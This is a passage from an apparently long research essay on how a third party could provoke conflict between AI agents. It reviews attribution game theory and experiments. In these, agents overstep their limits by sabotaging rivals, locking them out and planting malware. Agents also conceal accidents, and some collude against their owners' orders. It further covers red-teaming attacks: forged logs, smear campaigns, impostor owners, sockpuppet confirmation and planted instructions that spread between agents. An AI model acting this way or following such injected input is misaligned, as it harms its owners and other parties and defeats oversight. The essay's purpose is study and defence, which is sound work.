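Giving the defender a milder way to retaliate can also weaken deterrence, because a defender unsure who attacked will be tempted to use it instead of the harsher one. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence. That result should be applied cautiously here, because the model treats a mistaken strike as a fixed loss and leaves out retaliation by the innocent target.

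### Deciding on a response in advance

A government can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, for example by adopting a military doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it. Baliga and colleagues prove that under the best commitment, no attacker attacks more often than it would without one. After some signals, the defender retaliates at least as much as it would without the commitment, and usually more, but it may do best to retaliate less after ambiguous signals.

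In one example, a defender faces a single attacker and sees either a strong or a weak signal. The strong signal is three times as likely after an attack as without one, while the weak signal is equally likely either way. If the defender can't commit to a policy in advance, it retaliates half the time after either signal. The best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. Under this policy, the attacker attacks only when it has a lot to gain, rather than whenever it can. Giving up retaliation after the weak signal doesn't weaken deterrence, because an attacker that stayed peaceful would have faced that retaliation just as often.

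In a shorter essay, *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky turn this into advice for governments. They recommend retaliating aggressively when an attack's origin is clear and holding back when it isn't. They also want governments to concentrate on the adversaries whose behaviour a threat is most likely to change, who may not be the most aggressive ones. In their formal paper, they object to a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory, because the location of a server is weak evidence and the policy would increase the risk of punishing an innocent country.

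The advice to commit to retaliating after clear evidence works only if such evidence is hard to forge. A defender who underestimates the forgers may mistake an ambiguous signal for a conclusive one, and a firm promise to retaliate would then do the most damage.

### The blame game

So far, the defender's difficulty has been finding out who attacked, but a victim may also know who attacked and still keep quiet. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) analyses that choice in a two-player game. A decides whether to attack B, and if it does, B decides whether to blame A.

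A is either vulnerable to blame or not, and B is either knowledgeable, meaning that it can tell which type A is, or not. If B blames a vulnerable A, A loses l and B gains g, whether through a successful counterattack or a stronger reputation. If B blames an invulnerable A, A loses nothing, while a knowledgeable B loses c and an unknowledgeable B loses C, which is at least as large. B also loses by doing nothing, for example when the public is angry at a government's inaction. This loss is N for a knowledgeable B and n, which is no larger, for an unknowledgeable one.

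Suppose an unknowledgeable B thinks that A is vulnerable with probability v. Blaming A brings vg − (1 − v)C on average, and keeping quiet brings −n. Blame therefore pays if v is above

(C − n) / (g + C).

With the illustrative values C = 4, g = 2 and n = 1, B needs to be more than 50% confident. If public pressure raises n to 3, about 17% is enough. Pressure to respond therefore lowers the standard of proof, which is disturbing if evidence may be forged. However, v is the probability that blaming A will hurt A, which is not quite the probability that A is guilty. Edwards and colleagues say one reason blame might not hurt A is that the attack was too sophisticated to trace.

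Tolerating an attack is rational for an unknowledgeable B whose confidence is below the threshold. It is also rational for a knowledgeable B if A is invulnerable and inaction hurts B less than futile blame would (N < c). Edwards and colleagues use this to explain why, after Israel destroyed a nuclear facility Syria was building, Syria didn't immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. Syria probably knew who was responsible, but an accusation it couldn't act on would have made it look weak. By contrast, the United States publicly blamed Russia in 2016 for hacking the Democratic National Committee. President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work, but public pressure had made silence more damaging.

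Knowledge alone often fails to prevent attacks in this game. An invulnerable A always attacks, so peace is stable only if each side is vulnerable when it plays A. If A is vulnerable and B would blame it for an attack, A holds back when it would lose more from the blame than it would gain from the attack. Edwards and colleagues conclude that B can rarely protect itself just by getting better at attribution. But they see a danger in unequal attribution abilities, because a side that can't attribute attacks is a likely victim and may strike first.

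Edwards and colleagues then ask when a mischievous third party, or an accident, could break a peace between A and B. B has to suffer an attack and believe that A was responsible, and the conditions for blaming A have to hold. A then becomes the victim, and the conditions under which A would attack B have to hold as well. If they do, the peace collapses although neither side meant to break it. Edwards and colleagues discuss this only briefly and don't calculate how likely the whole sequence is.

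Their base model excludes cases in which B blames A while knowing that A is innocent. They call these false flag incidents, but B would be inventing a pretext with no outsider involved. B can still sincerely blame A by mistake in the game, and a third party can exploit that.

### Forgers who want a fight

The mimic in the model of Baliga and colleagues wants to escape punishment, and it is no better off if the defender retaliates against the party it imitated than if the defender does nothing. A provocateur does care whether the defender retaliates or does nothing. The third party in the blame game has no aims because it isn't a player. Baliga and Sjöström do model an outsider who tries to stir up aggression, but that outsider uses open messages, not forged evidence.

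In *False Flags*, a chapter on terrorism, Jenkins distinguishes several motives for false-flag attacks. One is deniability, which is what an attacker who mimics someone else wants. Another is to discredit opponents by blaming them for something repugnant. A third, which he calls destabilisation, is to provoke a general crisis in the hope of benefiting from it later. This motive comes closest to third-party provocation.

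The formula for guilt still applies to a provocateur, because it depends on how often each party attacks and what evidence its attacks leave, not on motives. In the two-suspect example, if suspect 2 imitated suspect 1 and attacked just as often, the belief in suspect 1's guilt would fall to 47%. That would suit a mimic who only wanted to hide, since a doubtful defender may punish nobody, but not a provocateur, who needs the defender to retaliate against suspect 1. Widespread awareness of forgery therefore offers some protection against being drawn into a fight, but it also makes it easier for ordinary attackers to avoid blame.

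The results about deterrence carry over less well. A threat to retaliate deters forgers who fear exposure but helps those who want the retaliation to happen. Baliga made this point in an interview for Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), saying that somebody hoping for a war between the United States and China has "every reason to do a hack that looks like China did it". The article adds that, while distrust of Russia was high, someone trying to start a conflict between the United States and Russia could exploit a blanket policy of overwhelming retaliation. Both claims are plausible, but neither is a formal result of the model.

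The model also stops once the defender has retaliated, which is when a conflict between two victims would begin. The essay by Baliga and colleagues opens with a fictional case that goes further. Iranian operatives steal American fighter-jet plans through a server in China, using North Korean coding techniques. The United States blames China and paralyses Chinese military networks for a week. Chinese leaders take the later talk of a mistake as a pretext and attack Washington's power grid, and the United States responds with a missile strike. The Iranians only meant to hide. Two states can evidently end up fighting over a forgery that wasn't meant to make them fight, so an investigator couldn't infer the forger's aim from the outcome.

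Retaliation against the wrong party need not spread like this. In their conclusion, Baliga and colleagues sketch a model, left for future work, in which every player can both attack and be attacked. If the wrongly punished party can't tell who hit it, it may not hit back, and misattribution would then act as a "firewall" against escalation. The warehouse had no such firewall, because B's agent had an accurate record of who took its slots.

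Models published since 2020 still seem to leave out an outsider who wants others to fight. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) includes only an attacker and a defender that can signal its ability to retaliate. Such outsiders do appear in less formal work. *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024), a collection of scenarios, includes one in which a state damages two others' cooperation in space by spying on one and planting clues that implicate the other. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) lists "spoilers" among the dangers to a truce. These are third parties who want a conflict to continue and can exploit the difficulty of attribution.

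Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse a simpler game, with one attacker and one defender, in which the defender sometimes mistakes peaceful behaviour for an attack. As long as such mistakes are fairly rare, making them more common increases both attacks and retaliation. The attacker has less reason to behave well if it may be punished anyway. The defender knows that its signals are unreliable, so it is willing to retaliate only if real attacks are frequent enough to justify it. The mistakes in this game arise by chance, but an outsider who kept causing false alarms, and whom both sides had learned to expect, would presumably have a similar effect.

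## Experiments on how AI agents treat rivals

Game theory shows when a provoked party does better by fighting, but not whether an AI agent will fight. Agents would be easier to provoke into conflict if they already tended to treat anyone who got in their way as an enemy. Researchers have looked for that tendency in experiments on agents without a third party provoking them.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

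The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of the same Claude model each received an order to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine, in a new programming language. Each order named a different language, so at most one copy could succeed. The copies did not know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes for each model and watched each one for four hours.

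All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, but the others were only following their own orders. The agents sabotaged each other by locking rivals out of the machine, repeatedly shutting down their programs, and planting malicious software, some of it self-replicating. Some disguised their code as another agent's. At least one Opus 4.6 agent planned this so that a rival's defences would treat its program as the rival's own. The mimic in Baliga and colleagues' model does the same. With three agents on the machine, a disguise could also have turned one rival against the other, but Anthropic does not report whether that happened.

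As in the warehouse, the fighting began when an agent found its work overwritten and mistook this for an attack. After the first act of sabotage, agents that believed they were under attack were right. The initial assumption had some basis, because a rival with contrary orders will keep overwriting an agent's work whether or not it means any harm. But an agent that assumes malice is less likely to take the easy step of asking a human which language to use.

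Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- *force*, where one agent locked the others out;
- *passivity*, where all the agents but one refused to go on;
- *truce*, where all the agents agreed on a way out, such as standing down;
- *unsettled*, where none of these happened within the four hours.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. Agents typically reached a truce by recognising that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. In many of these episodes, they removed their malicious code, left written apologies in the project's files and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it had behaved badly while its peers had behaved with integrity.

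The 98% figure is based on how the episodes ended, and some involved conflict before then. In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent won by force and only later reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily get along better, and can take forceful action sooner.

A truce may also work against the agents' owners. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent assigned Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losing agents then gave up the code and abandoned their own users' orders, which the users might object to if they were competing companies.

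Competition alone doesn't make these agents fight. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents acted as competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, probably because every seller can gain from a deal, whereas only one language could win. However, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. This fits the worry that agents built on the same model could all turn on each other at once if they received the same cue.

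*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, reports that language models in repeated games generally play tit-for-tat, rarely defecting first but retaliating when the other player defects. This is reassuring about unprovoked aggression, but a single false report of a defection can start a lasting cycle of retaliation between agents that play this way.

### Countries run by language models

Wargames test agents at much higher stakes. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one language model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. They tested five models, long since superseded, and ran each ten times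 from each of three starting points.

No model significantly de-escalated from any starting point. When the game began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average daily score per country rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions.

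The other two starting points were an invasion and a cyberattack, each by one country against another. GPT-4's average score was 11.8 after the cyberattack, compared with 9.8 in the neutral game, while GPT-3.5's fell from 20.9 to 17.8. Both changes were within the margin of error. These models escalated about as much without a provocation as with one, although averaging over eight countries could hide a strong reaction by the victim.

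A few words of instruction can change this behaviour considerably. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the neutral game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Prompting the model to reason privately about de-escalation before acting as each country cut the average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut it by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep language models out of national security work are premature, but they did not measure whether the countries that escalated less still achieved their goals.

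The most detailed recent study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-player games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, over 329 turns in total. The two players moved simultaneously. Each turn, a player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on cities.

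At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95%). The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. A game between two copies of Claude ended in seven turns, after one had threatened the other's cities. No player in any game chose any of the eight available concessions.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of the six without. The deadline may not be the only cause, because Payne built deadlines into particular scenarios, some of which also threatened the player's country with destruction.

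### Accidents and warnings in Payne's games

One feature of these games, a rule about accidents, comes close to provocation without involving an outsider. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a harsher one. The player learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the harsher action.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne had prompted the players to consider disclosing them, but none told its opponent that an escalation was unintended. Some tried to exploit the confusion. One Claude player reasoned that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate threat. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression, which Payne considers a case of the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances.

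It may be too harsh to call it an error when a player took an opponent's accident as deliberate. At least 85% of nuclear-level moves were not accidents, and players often deliberately went further than they had announced, so an opponent had good reason to suspect intent. It is more revealing that the players who had the accidents didn't admit them, even though they knew the moves were unintended and contrition can repair that kind of mistake. Their opponents might not have believed them.

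The other feature is a scenario in which intelligence reports warn that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike. Both sides apparently received the same briefing before either had decided anything, so each in effect received a false alarm about the other. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched a full nuclear attack on the fourth turn. Claude, playing against Gemini, first stood down, reasoning that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. On the fourth turn, it noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones.

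Payne ran no version without the warning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a planted warning. The briefing also stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would not. This gives each side a much stronger reason to strike if it expects the other to, and a player might strike first under those conditions even if it doubted the intelligence.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a smaller game in which two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, dispute a border. League and Dawson ran three versions, changing first Red's weapons and then its goal. The table shows how far each of these studies went toward testing provocation.

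| Study | Did it vary who seemed responsible? | Did it vary false information? | Was there an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, incompatible orders | No, but agents could disguise their work | No | No |
| Rivera and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Elbaum and Panter | No | No | No |
| Payne | No, but accidents looked deliberate | No, but one scenario included an alarming warning | No |
| League and Dawson | No | No | No |

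Interpretation matters more in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a game with human players. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives had to decide whether a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard, escorted by warships, was civilian, commercial or a military encroachment. ChatGPT played Russia, so the AI was on the side causing the uncertainty that the humans had to resolve.

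### Do the games create the aggression?

League and Dawson let the two countries set their own agendas at first. Both found ways to back down, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players resorted to nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could describe moves freely while Payne's chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

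If the goal is what matters, the agents most at risk of being provoked are those whose owners have told them to win something others also want. Anthropic's three agents fit that description, as do many agents that bid, book or negotiate.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame training data for language models' failure to de-escalate, because writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. They also argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models, not about how humans would fight a war. This is a serious objection to using such games to predict human wars, but not to using them to study AI agents.

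Payne anticipated the objection that Cold War settings prime the models to act like Cold War leaders. He replies that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently under the same framing. This answers the objection well for the differences between models, but less well for the behavior they shared. Several scenarios told the players that backing down would bring disaster, and a shared instruction like that could explain why no model made a concession in any of the 21 games.

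The accident rule has also drawn criticism. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that accidents could only make a move harsher, and that they caused two of the three full-scale nuclear attacks. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure how aggressive the models are. But for studying provocation, errors that only escalate are more realistic than balanced ones, since no provocateur would make a victim's rival look friendlier.

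Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that models already advise human strategists. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne adds that deception, reputation management and context-dependent risk-taking matter wherever the stakes are high. The games are therefore relevant beyond nuclear command, but they don't show that an agent would behave in a warehouse as it does in a fictional nuclear crisis.

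A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and might then behave better than usual or play to win because nothing is at stake. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling the models that their actions had real-world consequences and not mentioning a simulation. Payne's countries, State Alpha and State Beta, are plainly fictional. Anthropic does not report how often its agents suspected a test. This matters most for the best result, Mythos 5's 98%, because if Mythos 5 was better than the older models at recognising tests, it might have scored higher partly because it behaved better when it suspected one.

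Anthropic's strongest reply to the criticism that its experiment was artificial is that behaviour it had seen in a real deployment inspired it. Anthropic does not say what happened or how often, so this is some evidence that such clashes occur outside the laboratory, but not of how common they are. The experiment also gave the agents enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out, which owners can withhold. Anthropic itself expects agents in real use to behave less alike than the copies it tested, because they will have different backgrounds and makers.

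### From a quarrel to a provocation

The experiments are most informative about the fourth and fifth of the six links in the chain, a harmful response and retaliation. Both happened often without an outsider's encouragement, but how often varied so much with the model, its orders and the wording of its instructions that no single rate would be meaningful. An outsider who got two older Claude agents to start sabotaging each other might need to do little more to keep the conflict going, whereas the same attempt on two Mythos 5 agents might end with an apology.

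The third link, blaming the other agent, is harder to judge. Anthropic's agents concluded without any forged evidence that somebody was trying to stop them, and *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) also traces conflict between groups of simulated agents to perceived threats. But Anthropic's agents and Payne's players were generally dealing with real acts by real rivals and misjudged the motive, whereas the warehouse agents were wrong about whether anything had happened at all. An agent that readily assumes malice won't necessarily believe a forged log. In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested how well its models cope with a lying source.

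The truces bear on the sixth link, whether anybody corrects the error in time. They show that agents can stop a fight within hours and without human help, even after serious sabotage. However, Anthropic's agents were copies of one model, and their conflict really did have an innocent explanation. Each agent could confirm its own part of that explanation by checking its orders. The two warehouse agents could compare their orders and still find nothing to explain the cancellations.

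## Experiments on feeding AI agents false information

Several teams have tested whether AI agents would accept something like the forged log. They gave agents planted orders, false reports or messages from impostors, and recorded whether the agents believed them, passed them on or acted on them.

### Spotting a liar

Anthropic ran the cleanest test of whether an agent believes false information. In each episode, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it couldn't observe. Its only information came from four scripted informants, one of which lied about things that mattered to the decision, at a rate Anthropic set. The agent wasn't warned that a source might be unreliable, but the informants' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

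Anthropic compared the models with a policy that trusts every report and one that identifies the liar perfectly. Newer models came closer to the second. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

The newest model's result is encouraging, but the agent in the test could compare the liar's reports with those of three honest informants, while A's agent in the warehouse had only one log. A's agent could have looked for a second source, such as its own booking confirmations. The test doesn't show whether an agent would do that, because the test agent received overlapping reports without having to look for them.

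### Why general suspicion doesn't help

In a companion test by Anthropic, groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. The evidence all four shared favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents could evaluate the evidence but failed to pool it.

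The groups ignored a lone correct informant, but the informant was also partly at fault. Anthropic compares the result with research on human groups, where people who know something decisive often never mention it, or stop pressing it once the others agree.

Making every agent more suspicious would help in the first test and hurt in the second. A suspicious agent discounts claims that nobody else supports. That filters out the liar, whom honest informants contradict, but also the only agent that has the decisive fact. In the warehouse, only B's agent knows that it cancelled nothing. If A's agent trusts only what several sources confirm, it will reject B's true denial, and a provocateur who plants the same lie in two places will look better supported than B.

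Anthropic's conclusion is that trust has to depend on the source and the situation, as it does in courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) offers one way to do this, by weighting each agent's reports about others according to its record. An agent with v reports verified as true and f found to be false has a reputation of

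(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent's score starts at 2/3 and drops to 1/3 after three false reports. But an agent that files one true report for every two false ones also settles near 1/3 and keeps some influence indefinitely. A refined version therefore counts each false report several times as heavily as a true one. Both versions need someone to check the reports, and neither helps if a liar can send false reports through an agent with a good record.

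Pooling many agents' opinions gives some protection against false information. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulates agents that rate one another after each interaction, including slanderers who give honest agents the lowest possible score. The system wrongly condemned almost no honest agents while slanderers were a minority, but it condemned nearly all of them as slanderers approached half of the raters. A provocateur therefore seems to need to control about half the raters, unless honest agents join in the slander on their own.

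### A smear that other agents supported

*Red-teaming a network of agents* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes several attacks, including one that honest agents joined. The tests took place on a live internal platform with over 100 agents, each acting for a human. The agents ran on several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to variants of the GPT-5 class, and had been interacting for weeks. They posted in a public forum, sent private messages, traded goods and voted on each other's posts. An agent with a low score lost access to some tools.

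In one attack, testers manipulated an agent with an established reputation into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few more agents to vote and comment. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted the claim. Agents made up supporting details, including that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent objected that the thread was "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. Nothing on the platform connected the campaign to the testers, and the first agent's owner had neither written nor approved the post.

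In the warehouse, the provocateur had to forge all the evidence, but here the victims' peers produced some of it, and an investigator would have found dozens of apparent witnesses. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which agents that repeat or paraphrase a story create apparent agreement without adding evidence.

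Microsoft Research describes a single campaign and doesn't say how many of the 42 agents the attacker had nudged. It also ran no comparison in which an unknown agent made the same claim, so the borrowed reputation may have mattered less than the early votes. The harm was also one-sided. Microsoft Research doesn't report that the target retaliated, or even that it lost access to any tools.

Agents can go along with a majority without outside pressure. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that repeated discussion pulled groups toward the majority view even when the moderating agent initially opposed it. When they marked one agent as an authority, others dropped plans that met the required standards in favour of that agent's position.

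An agent that checks a claim with others can still be deceived if the attacker controls them. In another of Microsoft Research's tests, three fake accounts told the same story and named each other as independent confirmation. Many agents carried out what looked like careful verification and then disclosed private information. Some refused, including one that said agreement among accounts was not a credential.

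Other attacks suggest that it could be hard to find the provocateur and correct the error. When an attacker asked one agent to get information from another, the first agent rewrote the request in its own words, and the second saw no trace of the attacker. Agents also forwarded made-up security alerts to their human owners, so an owner who steps in to stop a fight may already have heard the provocateur's version from their own agent.

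The network also developed some resistance. After several attacks, one agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post and spread in much the same way as the smear had. Other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

### Impostors and planted rules

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let twenty AI researchers try to break a small group of agents over two weeks. The agents ran on Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. They had email accounts, long-term memory and wide control of their own machines, and they talked to people and each other on the chat service Discord. The paper presents eleven case studies, followed by several attacks that failed.

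One case tested whether an agent could recognise its owner. A researcher took the owner's display name in a channel where the agent already distrusted the researcher. The agent noticed that the account was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, without that history, it accepted the same impostor without checking the account, then deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative control. Giving the agent its owner's permanent account number would partly fix this on Discord, but agents that work across many services may not have such a number.

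In the case closest to third-party provocation, an outsider persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt rules from a shared document that the outsider could keep editing. The outsider later added harmful rules. Ash at first refused about half the time, but eventually complied with every instruction after some rewording. It removed people from the server and sent another agent, Flux, six manipulative emails intended to make Flux shut itself down. Ash also shared the document with a third agent, unprompted, and explained it. Sharing between agents was useful elsewhere in the study, when one agent taught another how to download research papers.

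Here an outsider's injected input did lead one agent to try to harm another. Ash was following instructions in the document and didn't need a grievance against Flux. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Flux shut down or retaliated. The two agents shared a server belonging to Ash's owner, so this wasn't a conflict between two owners' agents.

In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a named person was planning violence and asked it to spread the accusation. Ash emailed its whole contact list within minutes. Only an unrelated suspension kept it from also posting the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

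Some attempts failed. An agent refused to broadcast a message containing hidden instructions for other agents, even after the researcher disguised the instructions in several ways. Two agents, Doug and Mira, correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. However, they checked the claim by asking the owner on Discord, through one of the accounts that the email said was compromised. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support. If the warning had been true, the same check would still have reassured them.

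Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often. They gave the agents more freedom than the software is meant to allow and let strangers talk to them, against the software's security advice. The cases are good evidence that these weaknesses exist, but the eleven successes and handful of failed attempts can't be used to estimate a success rate.

### When the accused agent gives in

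An agent accused or attacked without cause may give in, although the warehouse story assumes that it will defend itself. In another Agents of Chaos case, Ash had published six researchers' names without their consent, and one of them complained. The researcher rejected each remedy that Ash offered and demanded a bigger one. Ash deleted the names from its memory, showed what it had removed and finally agreed to leave the server. It went back on this agreement as soon as its owner told it to stay.

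Ash had done something wrong, but *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents also damage correct work after a false accusation. In this test, the agent's work is correct, but the evidence for that is in a system the agent can't access. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. The test records whether the agent accepts blame, whether it changes its work, and what later goes wrong as a result.

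An agent that gives in this easily might prevent a feud because it would apologise even when innocent, unlike a contrite player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But its apology would also look like a confession. If B's agent apologised for cancellations it never made, A's owner would have better evidence against B than the forged log, and the provocateur could repeat the trick.

### Orders that spread, and the price of resisting them

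In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured how a planted order spreads between agents. Seven agents with different jobs ran a simulated research laboratory. After they had started work, one of them received an order that would destroy equipment if the agent with the right job carried it out. The recipient had a different job, so the order could do damage only if it reached that agent. Agents often reworded the order as they passed it along.

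Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 23% of the simulations. Peigné and colleagues then tested two kinds of defence. One was a written instruction to watch for suspicious messages. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of safely handling an unrelated malicious message. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns the other agents.

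The researchers tested whether the defences made the agents less likely to follow harmless requests by giving them unusual ones and counting how many they followed. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

| Defence | Attack failed | Harmless requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction, passive | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction, active | 87.8% | 60.7% |
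| False memory, passive | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory, active | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Peigné and colleagues summarise this as a trade-off between security and cooperation, but on average only the written instructions reduced cooperation. The active false memory gave the most protection, with no measurable loss of cooperation. The instructions probably made the agents suspicious in general, while the memory showed them one example of what to refuse.

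The averages combine very different results from individual models. With written instructions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o stopped every attack, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with the passive instructions and to 17% with the active ones. The same instructions made GPT-3.5 less secure. GPT-4o mini failed half the time with or without the passive false memory.

Following odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, but it is relevant to provocation because a message that could stop a fight is likely to be odd. If B's agent wrote that somebody had forged the log and asked A's agent to hold off, A's agent might well ignore the message if it had been trained to distrust anything unusual.

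### One attack, many success rates

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested 300 attacks of six kinds on teams of four agents in fields such as finance and health care, using ten models. The results depended heavily on how the agents worked together. Adding a false claim that a request came from someone in authority worked 82% of the time, on average, in teams whose members handed tasks to each other freely. Instructions hidden in material the agents read worked 27% of the time when a lead agent directed the team, and 56% when the agents took turns in a fixed order.

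Such gaps depend on how the agents are organised as well as on the model. GPT-4o obeyed the hidden orders in 8% of cases under a lead agent and in 50% when the agents took turns. In one run, an agent flagged a request to delete all of a school's quiz records as possibly malicious but deleted them anyway.

*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six existing systems for teams of agents in 1,356 test cases, each with one compromised agent or channel. In coding tasks with GPT-4o mini, attempts to make the team do something its user hadn't asked for always succeeded against MetaGPT and LLM Debate, but only 20% of the time against CAMEL. However, CAMEL solved just 14% of the coding tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with more than half for the others. An and colleagues think CAMEL often failed to carry out the attacker's orders for the same reason that it failed at the coding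 tasks.

Defences against one kind of attack sometimes helped another. Repeating the user's task to the agents cut the success rate of some attacks on MetaGPT from 79% to 10%, but raised the success rate of attacks meant to extract private data from 60% to 72%. An and colleagues designed a defence that removes whatever an agent doesn't need for its task, and it nearly eliminated several kinds of attack. Against attacks that disrupt the agents' work, for example with misleading information, it worked very well on MetaGPT, made little difference on AutoGen, and left AgentVerse worse off.

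A filter that keeps only task-relevant material would probably keep a booking record forged to provoke conflict between agents, because a booking agent needs booking records for its task.

Both benchmarks used models that are now old. Newer models did better in Anthropic's test of lying informants, but An and colleagues found that GPT-4o was easier to attack than the smaller GPT-4o mini, so greater ability doesn't guarantee more resistance. The agents in both benchmarks also worked as a team for one user, so an attack could ruin their work but couldn't start a conflict between agents with rival owners.

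### Agents with different owners

*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that belong to different people and can each see only their own owner's files, rules and tools. The agents have to bargain, bid, plan trips, write software, coordinate medical cases or trade. Each of the 124 tasks has one normal version and four in which the researchers add hostile messages, files or records, including forged evidence. An attack counts as successful only if the agents themselves act on this material and harm results.

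This tests whether false input gets through to agents that, like A and B, can't inspect each other's records. The harms Wang and colleagues count are disrupted cooperation, corrupted tools or evidence, leaked private information and unauthorized decisions. They don't count one owner's agent attacking another's because of a false accusation, or the other agent retaliating.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents could retaliate against each other. They ran rival powers in a game, building industry and armies and attacking their neighbours. The researchers falsely told them all that green energy would regenerate a shared environment, when it could only slow the damage. The agents fought, and some lied about whom they would attack next, even without permission to lie. They attacked more when they could see their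 neighbours' status. But the false information was about the environment, not a rival, so the experiment didn't test whether a false accusation would start a war.

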